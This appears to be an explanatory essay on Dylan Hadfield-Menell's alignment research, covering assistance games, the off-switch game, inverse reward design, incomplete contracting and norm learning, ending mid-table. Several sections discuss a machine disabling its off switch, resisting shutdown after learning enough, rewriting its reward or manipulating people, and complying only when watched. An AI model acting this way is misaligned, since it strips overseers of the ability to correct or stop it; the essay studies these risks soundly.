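# Dylan Hadfield-Menell on AI alignment, from assistance games to incomplete contracts and norms

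## What is an assistance game, and when would a machine let itself be switched off?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He began in robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, under Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, and turned to alignment early in his doctorate. In a podcast interview from those years, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he said that he and Russell started by asking what a system that does the right thing, at least in theory, would look like when the mathematics of AI starts from a given objective.

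Much of that mathematics rests on the Markov decision process, a model of decisions over time. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the machine, and the chance that each action leads from one state to another. It also includes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state and action. The machine tries to make the total of these numbers as large as possible over time. The reward function that designers write down or train is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people value. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook that Russell co-wrote, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over.

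Economists study this problem in employment, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. They ask how an employer can set pay so that an employee's self-interest serves the firm. Unlike an employee, who has desires of their own, a machine has only the objective its designers install, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the misalignment entirely to missing information. If designers could state the right reward function, they could solve the problem by programming it in.

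Instead of being told a person's objective, a robot can infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or close to it. If the robot simply adopts that reward function as its own, watching its owner get coffee every morning will lead it to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the owner's reward. A deeper problem is that IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A decent teacher would show where the spare supplies are, explain the buttons, and expect the pupil to ask questions.

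### The game

The assistance game puts both people and machines into the model. A person and a robot share one reward function, and only the person knows it. The 2016 paper calls its version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and defines it by these parts:

- a set of world states *S*, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule *T* giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
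- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ, but only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot both act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot has to learn about θ from what the human does. This gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, although the objective doesn't explicitly reward either.

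The paper's first main result is that such a game can be reduced to a single-agent problem. Cooperative games in which each player holds private information are generally very hard to solve, and known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL the only private information is θ, so the game can be treated as a problem for one coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for choosing an action based on θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state consists only of the world state and θ. The robot can therefore play optimally while remembering nothing of the past except its current belief about θ.

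Even with this saving, solving the game takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible instruction sheets grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. It also relaxed the requirement that the human be rational. The coordinator is a fiction, as the 2016 paper concedes, because nobody can program a person to follow a policy agreed in advance.

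The other main result is that an expert demonstration is often a poor way to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make staples and paperclips. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a pure expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

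Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the effect in a navigation task on a grid. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random position and steered alone. Rewards depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map, and the team tested 500 randomly drawn reward parameters in each condition. The robot always used a standard IRL algorithm. The simulated human either demonstrated expertly or followed an approximate teaching policy, which gives up some reward to show the robot more of the map. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is, while the teacher visits both good areas. The teaching policy did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward lost through the robot's misjudgement of θ (every F above 962, p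 < .0001). These effects are very large, but because the human was simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether real people would teach this way.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the weakness of plain observation more precise by describing an "inference ceiling". If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, watching a person pursue the first goal can never make the robot certain of it, even if she is perfectly rational. The paper connects this ceiling to failures to accept correction. Its remedy is again for the person to act to teach the robot, and for the robot to interpret her actions as teaching.

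### The off switch

When Russell spoke about the risks of advanced AI, people often replied that they could just turn the machine off, Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021). Russell's answer was that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any fixed goal can achieve it better by staying on, even if it has no survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would instead have an incentive to let people switch it off.

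The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is *U*. It does not know *U* but has a probability distribution over it. It can act immediately without consulting the human, which is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human never errs. She allows the action when *U* is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of E[max(*U*, 0)]. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is on average at least as good as acting immediately or switching itself off. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot's incentive to wait equals the smaller of the expected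 benefit it would forgo by switching itself off and the expected harm it would do by acting regardless.

In an invented example, a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a faultless human yields 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she instead makes the wrong call at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the limit is always the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong, so the robot defers to people who err less often than it does.

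The paper uses a gentler model of error, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might. The first is what it gains because her choices track *U*. A human who presses the switch at random gives the robot no reason to wait at all. The authors' own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone: the task is clear, the passenger's judgement is poor, and the car should not offer an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any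 pattern of belief and human error, and found that five statistics settle the robot's choice.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### If the robot has the wrong model

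The theorem holds only if the robot is uncertain in the right way. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error makes the robot ignore orders. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The robot has the correct formula 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error gives it 2 + 52θ, so the action looks better than the alternative whatever θ is. The human's orders then can't change the robot's choice, because they only give it information about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and the action then produces a loss of 50. Those cases alone take 2.5 off the expected value of the game, in which the highest possible payoff is 2. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot has no more reason to obey it than any other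 order.

Hard-coding the machine to obey the button raises the game's expected value to 0.9, but this fix fails when Carey lets the machine take a route on which it never encounters the button. He asks for a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, and a machine with no incentive to remove that module even when much of its model is wrong. He thought such a design was feasible within CIRL, so he was objecting to relying on uncertainty alone rather than rejecting the framework.

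Hadfield-Menell had been working on a similar problem. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), which he co-wrote with lead author Smitha Milli, repeats the off-switch game over many rounds. He told AXRP that a robot whose model includes irrelevant features eventually learns to ignore them, but one whose model lacks features that people care about can become confidently wrong, and may even disobey in the first round. He concluded that a robot should evaluate orders only where its designers have good reason to think they captured what matters, and should otherwise obey, at least for a long initial period. The paper also proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a while, checks whether its model predicts them, and defers permanently if it does not. Carey responded with the example of a machine whose code treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order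 perfectly, so it passes the check, and then takes the bad action every time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised a more sweeping objection. Its essay *updated deference* grants that an uncertain machine might prefer shutdown to acting on a guess, but argues that a capable machine would do better to avoid shutdown, study people until there is nothing left to learn, and then act on what it has learned. If the machine can foresee this, it has reason to resist shutdown now. *The Off-Switch Game* had already noted this possibility in its conclusion. In its model the switch is the only source of information, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

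Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) put the argument to Russell, whose centre at Berkeley is CHAI. He replied that learning human values by a sound procedure is far easier than writing them down, much as it is easier to find the square root of a trillion-digit number with a proven algorithm than by guessing. He also held that a machine that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually would still let itself be shut off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky accepted that a learning rule is simpler than a full list of values, but argued that if the rule converges on something people do not want, having learned it from people does not make the machine accept correction.

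Hadfield-Menell has largely accepted this mechanism. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said we should expect a learning system to lose its incentive to accept oversight over time. When AXRP pressed him on this, he said that people's preferences may drift, so there is always more to learn; that if the uncertainty really had gone and the inference had been set up correctly, no off switch would be needed; and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that tend towards fully rational behaviour. The second answer holds if the true reward is among the robot's candidates and its model of human behaviour is right, because people would then have no wish to stop the machine when it stops deferring. If either condition fails, the machine stops deferring while wrong, and Carey's sign error is a small example of how. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely designers are to get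 the prior right, not about the mathematics, and the off-switch theorem does not address that likelihood.

### If the two sides know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, leave the priors correct and the human rational, and drop a different assumption: that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example a person wants some files deleted. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

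| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. Part of the gain comes from the user being able to infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks. So the best policy for a perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user includes sometimes running code without asking her.

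If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the results can be counterintuitive. In a variant with three system versions, letting the person see her full version number raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant ask less often. Giving the assistant one additional message to send can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

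In every optimal solution, bypassing the person leaves her better off on average, by her own standards. But an outside observer cannot distinguish an assistant that skips the question because it knows better from one that skips it because its reward is wrong. The obvious ways to encourage deference, such as giving the human more information, can instead reduce it. Garber and colleagues also assume that there is only one decision and that giving feedback takes the human no time or effort.

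### Solving the game at scale

For years, work on assistance games consisted of theory and toy examples, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan, tried a much larger problem. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a player sees the blueprint of a house and an assistant does not. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each block correctly placed or removed earns them both a point, and each mistake loses them both a point.

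PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best-tuned version built only about 7 per cent of the house. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The authors point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

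AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. That search requires the rewards and the other player's actions. The assistant isn't given either, so its neural network learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action. Training also required a simulated human, and the best one combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 building sessions.

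They compared the result with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI products. One predicted what the player would do next, as code-completion tools do, and the other was further trained to imitate an expert helper. When paired with the simulated human, the assistants scored as follows.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
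| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players then built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with each of three helpers in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

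This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved, at least approximately, well beyond toy size. However, the experiments lack the most important comparison, a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots. The team did not run one because RLHF does not suit a game in which most single moves, such as a step to the left, cannot be judged alone. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how their approach might extend to language models, with chat messages as actions and a hidden task description as θ. Good performance also does not guarantee optimal play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) counts AssistanceZero among the methods that work in practice, treats designing algorithms that provably play such games optimally as an open problem, and proposes learning dynamics for one subclass, communication games.

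The Minecraft experiment also did not test the off switch, and it could not have tested Carey's objection, because the true reward there is the distance to a blueprint and nothing the player cares about can be missing from the model. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he regards assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much to reduce the gravest risks. He kept returning to the problem of missing features, which are things people care about that the model leaves out. In his example, Facebook can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. *The Off-Switch Game* had already compared the impossibility of specifying the right reward for every situation to a problem economists had long studied in contracts.

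## Why did he come to treat a reward function as an incomplete contract?

Assistance games assume a machine that is suitably uncertain about what people want, but in practice designers usually write a reward function and the machine takes it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the machine should instead treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it based on the situations the designer had in mind. Listeners do something similar when they hear that some of the apples are red. They usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

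In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for keeping off the grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava. A reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so the reward she wrote isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

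To formalise this, the authors treat a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let *v* be the weights Alice wrote, *w* the true weights and *M* the training environment. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in *M*, as judged by the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

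P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

Here φ(*v*) lists the average feature totals of the robot's journeys in *M* when it pursues *v*, so *w*·φ(*v*) is what those journeys are worth if *w* is the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, which stops the robot from favouring a *w* merely because it scores all behaviour highly. No journey in *M* crosses lava, so the lava total is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and *Z*(*w*). If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, reading the reward doesn't change its belief about the lava weight.

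To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. Rewards are only meaningful relative to one another, so the method also needs a reference point. Typical behaviour in training worked best of the three reference points tested.

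They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other indicated the target. A literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. In simple versions like this one, the cautious robot avoided lava reliably. It also did well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained on the familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

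The experiments used proxy rewards chosen at random or by the researchers, not ones written by real designers. The method also works only if the robot's candidates include something close to the true reward, a condition the off-switch results share. And because the robot avoids anything new, it would steer around a giant pot of gold as carefully as around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

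### Why rewards have gaps

Inverse reward design treats the gap as one designer's oversight. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Southern California, next asked why such gaps keep appearing. Their 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compares a reward function with a contract. Economists call the ideal a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but people can rarely write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

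Economists and lawyers have catalogued the reasons, and the authors match each with a reason for misspecified rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Nobody can think of every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Courts can't verify some things, or words can't describe them | Known techniques can't make a machine learn some rewards |
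| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| The parties withhold information strategically | Designers hide information to improve learning, or a machine hides it to preserve its reward |

Some of these gaps are deliberate, because it can be wiser to leave a term open when better information will arrive later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore ask which incomplete reward function works best, just as economists ask which incomplete contract works best.

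### Two lessons from economics

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner decides what happens. Economists found that two parties jointly earn most when the owner is the one whose uncontracted decisions matter more. If that is the agent, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of each choice. The equivalent for a machine is to give it the true human utility function, but "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" acknowledges that this is the problem alignment researchers already face. The paper suggests adding information about wider results to the reward. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and penalised for bad publicity. The paper cites the Google algorithm that labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all such measures.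 The broader proxy is still incomplete, because a company can prosper while its users or other people are worse off.

The other lesson is about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken the incentive on the measurable task to protect the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults. Similarly, designers who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for courtesy to other drivers might need to weaken its reward for speed.

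*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented in 2020, formalized this concern as a theorem. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the paper's model as an extreme case of multi-tasking, in which the principal measures some tasks perfectly and others not at all.

In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that proxy. The theorem gives conditions under which this eventually makes the person worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises. They are:

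- for every level of utility *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In an invented example, a robot splits 10 units between two goods, *a* and *b*. Their true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy includes only *a*.

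| *a* | *b* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

A robot that starts from the top row raises the true value until it reaches the even split. After that, its score keeps rising while the true value falls, without limit as *b* approaches zero. Both conditions are needed for this unlimited loss. If something prevented *b* from falling below 1, the true value would fall no lower than 2.20. If the true value were simply *a* + *b*, every split would be worth 10 and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

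Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the proxy includes only the first two, overall value rises, levels off and then drops as the system optimizes the proxy. The same happens with any other pair.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute as it found it. Any gain measured by the proxy is then a real gain. In the invented example, the robot could use idle resources to produce more *a*, but it could not take anything from *b*. However, it is hard to tell a robot to preserve many things that nobody has written down.

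The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and replaces the proxy, keeps it or switches the robot off. If the robot might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. This remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted good only to get more of a rewarded one. The person should then reward whichever attributes currently add most value per unit of resources. At the 1/9 split, a little more *a* is worth nine times as much as the same amount of *b*, so she rewards *a*, and she stops the robot when the two are equal. The robot must change the world slowly enough for her to react, and must not interfere with her ability to change its goal. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), he said that a proxy used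 this way only has to point in a direction that is an improvement for now, and doesn't have to define what people want in the long run.

In theory, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. But the human in the model can see every attribute and knows how much she values it. Designers leave community well-being out of a proxy largely because it is hard to measure, and they can't correct a decline they don't notice. A study in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation offers some practical support for revising rewards. People gave a robot a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot combined them using inverse reward design. This approach took participants less mental effort and carried over well to new situations.

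Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how easily designers could avoid the worst outcomes, which the theorem left open. They study objectives that score only results, not how the machine achieves them. A machine that knows nothing about the world and acts at random leaves things roughly as they are, while one that knows the world thoroughly and pursues an arbitrary goal remakes it. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective of this kind ends in catastrophe if the machine is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable. Similarly, in the two-goods example, a robot too weak to push past the even split would serve its owner better than a stronger one.

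### The robot, the boxes and the vase

One way to fill the gaps in a reward function is for a person to keep revising it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more emphasis on another, which they took from contract law. They start with an example that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded for each box it delivers. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function does not account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

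If the principal hired a person on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, she would walk round the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and one of these penalises breaking the vase. She might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation, be criticised or just feel guilty. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they can leave a lot out. The implied terms also protect her by excusing her from finishing the job if the principal locks her out.

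"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" conjectures that any robust solution to alignment will also need normative resources from outside the reward written for a particular task. The machine needs the mover's ability to predict what the people around her would condemn, whatever their rules are. The paper considers programming in a community's values as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether the robot should avoid breaking the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A rule to disturb as little as possible would get some of these cases wrong, and so would a robot that avoided everything new.

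They regard this as a distinct research programme from learning preferences. Researchers can study an individual's preferences by observing that person's choices, but a norm is a stable pattern in a group that emerges from many people's interactions and can't be reduced to what each of them prefers. Preferences may even result from norms. The mover may seem to prefer walking round the vase because she has already worked out how others would react. A machine that learned only her preference would have no basis for adapting when those reactions changed.

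Predicting disapproval isn't enough unless it affects what the machine does. Fines and exclusion seem hard to apply to a machine, so the paper turns to the penalties people impose on themselves, such as shame and guilt. It proposes that the machine should assign a loss to any action it predicts a community would judge wrongful in context.

Two recent works challenge this step. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that reinforcement learning turns "do not do X" into "doing X costs something if noticed". Training can score only observed behaviour, so its data can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when someone might be watching. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that a reward can instil a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, so it can't rule the action out. On this account, the solution would be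 to enforce norms through something other than the training reward, where the model can't alter them.

That is close to the 2018 conjecture, but it counts against the mechanism proposed alongside it, which brings the norm back into the reward as a loss. In principle, this loss could also apply to acts nobody sees, because it depends on how a community would judge them. But it is hard to confirm from a machine's behaviour in training that it has learned to avoid acts the community would condemn, rather than to avoid detection.

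### Does the comparison with contracts hold?

Contracts exist because the parties have different interests, but Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had noted in 2016 that a machine has only the goal its designers give it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves. They agree that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but reply that the machine acts on the reward as written. Once that reward differs from what the designer wants, either can do well while the other does badly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if there is any such difference, so the term covers ordinary systems already in use. A strongly strategic system would also defend its goal by rewriting its reward, altering its hardware or manipulating people.

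They admit that their ideas about strongly strategic systems are speculative. One is that a machine's willingness to ask for human input might indicate how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned machine loses more when it is overruled. But a clever machine could ask only when it expects humans to agree with it. Another is that designers may have to "buy out" such a machine before it accepts a new reward, so they should choose the first reward with later changes in mind.

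The reply succeeds for systems that are barely strategic, if at all, such as a robot that fails to notice a vase. The lesson about multi-tasking and the 2020 theorem require only that a machine pursue an incomplete measure, whether or not it has anything like interests. Results that rely on bargaining, wages or concealment transfer less well. Hadfield-Menell took a similar view in his dissertation, writing that an artificial agent's preferences are "much more of a blank slate" and that the strategic reasons for incompleteness don't carry over as readily. He expected those reasons to return once several people were involved, such as a designer and a user with different aims.

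*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay co-written by Tom Davidson, finds other weak points. Most economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, whereas the fear about AI is that it will do something nobody foresaw. An extensive search for the essay found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not be true when the agent is a very powerful machine. The first criticism weakens the 2018 paper less than it weakens economic models in general, because the paper's argument starts from unforeseen events.

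One commenter replied that the "contract" needs no outside enforcement because it is the machine's own motivation. If so, the vase is in more danger, because the machine carries out the stated terms exactly and no court or colleague supplies the missing ones.

Researchers still use the comparison. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) groups assistance games and incomplete contracting as ways of treating alignment as a principal-agent problem. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) borrows the idea that institutions change the consequences people face for an action, not what people want, and proposes doing the same for the parts of an AI system. That distinction is less clear for a machine trained on a single reward, because people have wants before any institution attaches consequences to their actions, while the machine's goals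 and the consequences of its actions both come from the reward.

The mover has spent her life among other people's rules, while the robot in the example has only its reward. This difference matters more than her having interests of her own, because it lets her employer leave most of the contract unwritten.

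## Can machines learn a community's norms, and has this been shown?

Designers who want a machine to know what the mover knows about other people's rules need an account of what those rules are and what keeps them in place. Hadfield-Menell's work with Gillian Hadfield relies on an account she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast modelled a society with no police, where the only penalties are those that ordinary members choose to impose, and showed that such penalties can be enough to deter wrongdoing. They cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe as communities that came close to this model.

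Hadfield and Weingast ask why people who weren't harmed would bother to punish, and how they all come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. Once people punish the same things, self-interested people comply to avoid punishment, which here means any sanction, including mockery or a refusal to do business. In their theory, people may punish because they enjoy punishing wrongdoers, fear criticism for letting an offence pass, or want to show that the rules still have support.

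Members of a group need a classification institution to punish the same things. This is whatever they use to tell which behaviour is punishable. In a small band it may just be talk around the fire, and a newcomer can learn the classification only by watching what people avoid and what they punish. Larger groups have more disputes and more new situations, so they turn to elders, courts or legislatures. Even a court's rulings matter only if people expect one another to act on them.

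On this account, a norm is a stable pattern in what people do and punish. It can change while the written rule stays the same, so a machine can't learn it from the written rules alone. The theory assumes nothing about a community's members except that they pursue their own interests, so in principle a machine could be a member.

### Why pointless rules are useful

Awá men, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm afterwards. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The villagers mock the one man who makes his arrows extra long and with bright feathers. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out what arrows are for would skip many of these steps and so break the community's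 rules.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this case to introduce silly rules, which are enforced but have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. The people who follow them may take them very seriously. The paper describes a simulation built to find out what such rules do for a group.

Each simulated group has 100 members, who meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider decides whether to break a rule at one member's expense while the other looks on. Some members always punish violations and others never do. Punishers signal at every meeting that they will punish, which slightly lowers their scores, and the outsider complies only if the onlooker is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the outsider's choice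 doesn't affect the victim's score.

If signalling is free, membership has a positive payoff only when more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the onlookers they have met, and they can leave for good at any time for a payoff of zero. Silly rules add meetings without replacing any important ones. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, a member observes ten onlookers for each important meeting instead of one. The member can then find out whether enforcement still works before risking much on it. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors prove that, with free signalling, as the share of silly meetings approaches 100 per cent, members do as well as if they had known the true share of punishers from the start.

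They ran 1,000 groups in each of three situations. In the table, a starting belief of 30:20 means members begin as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting belief | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
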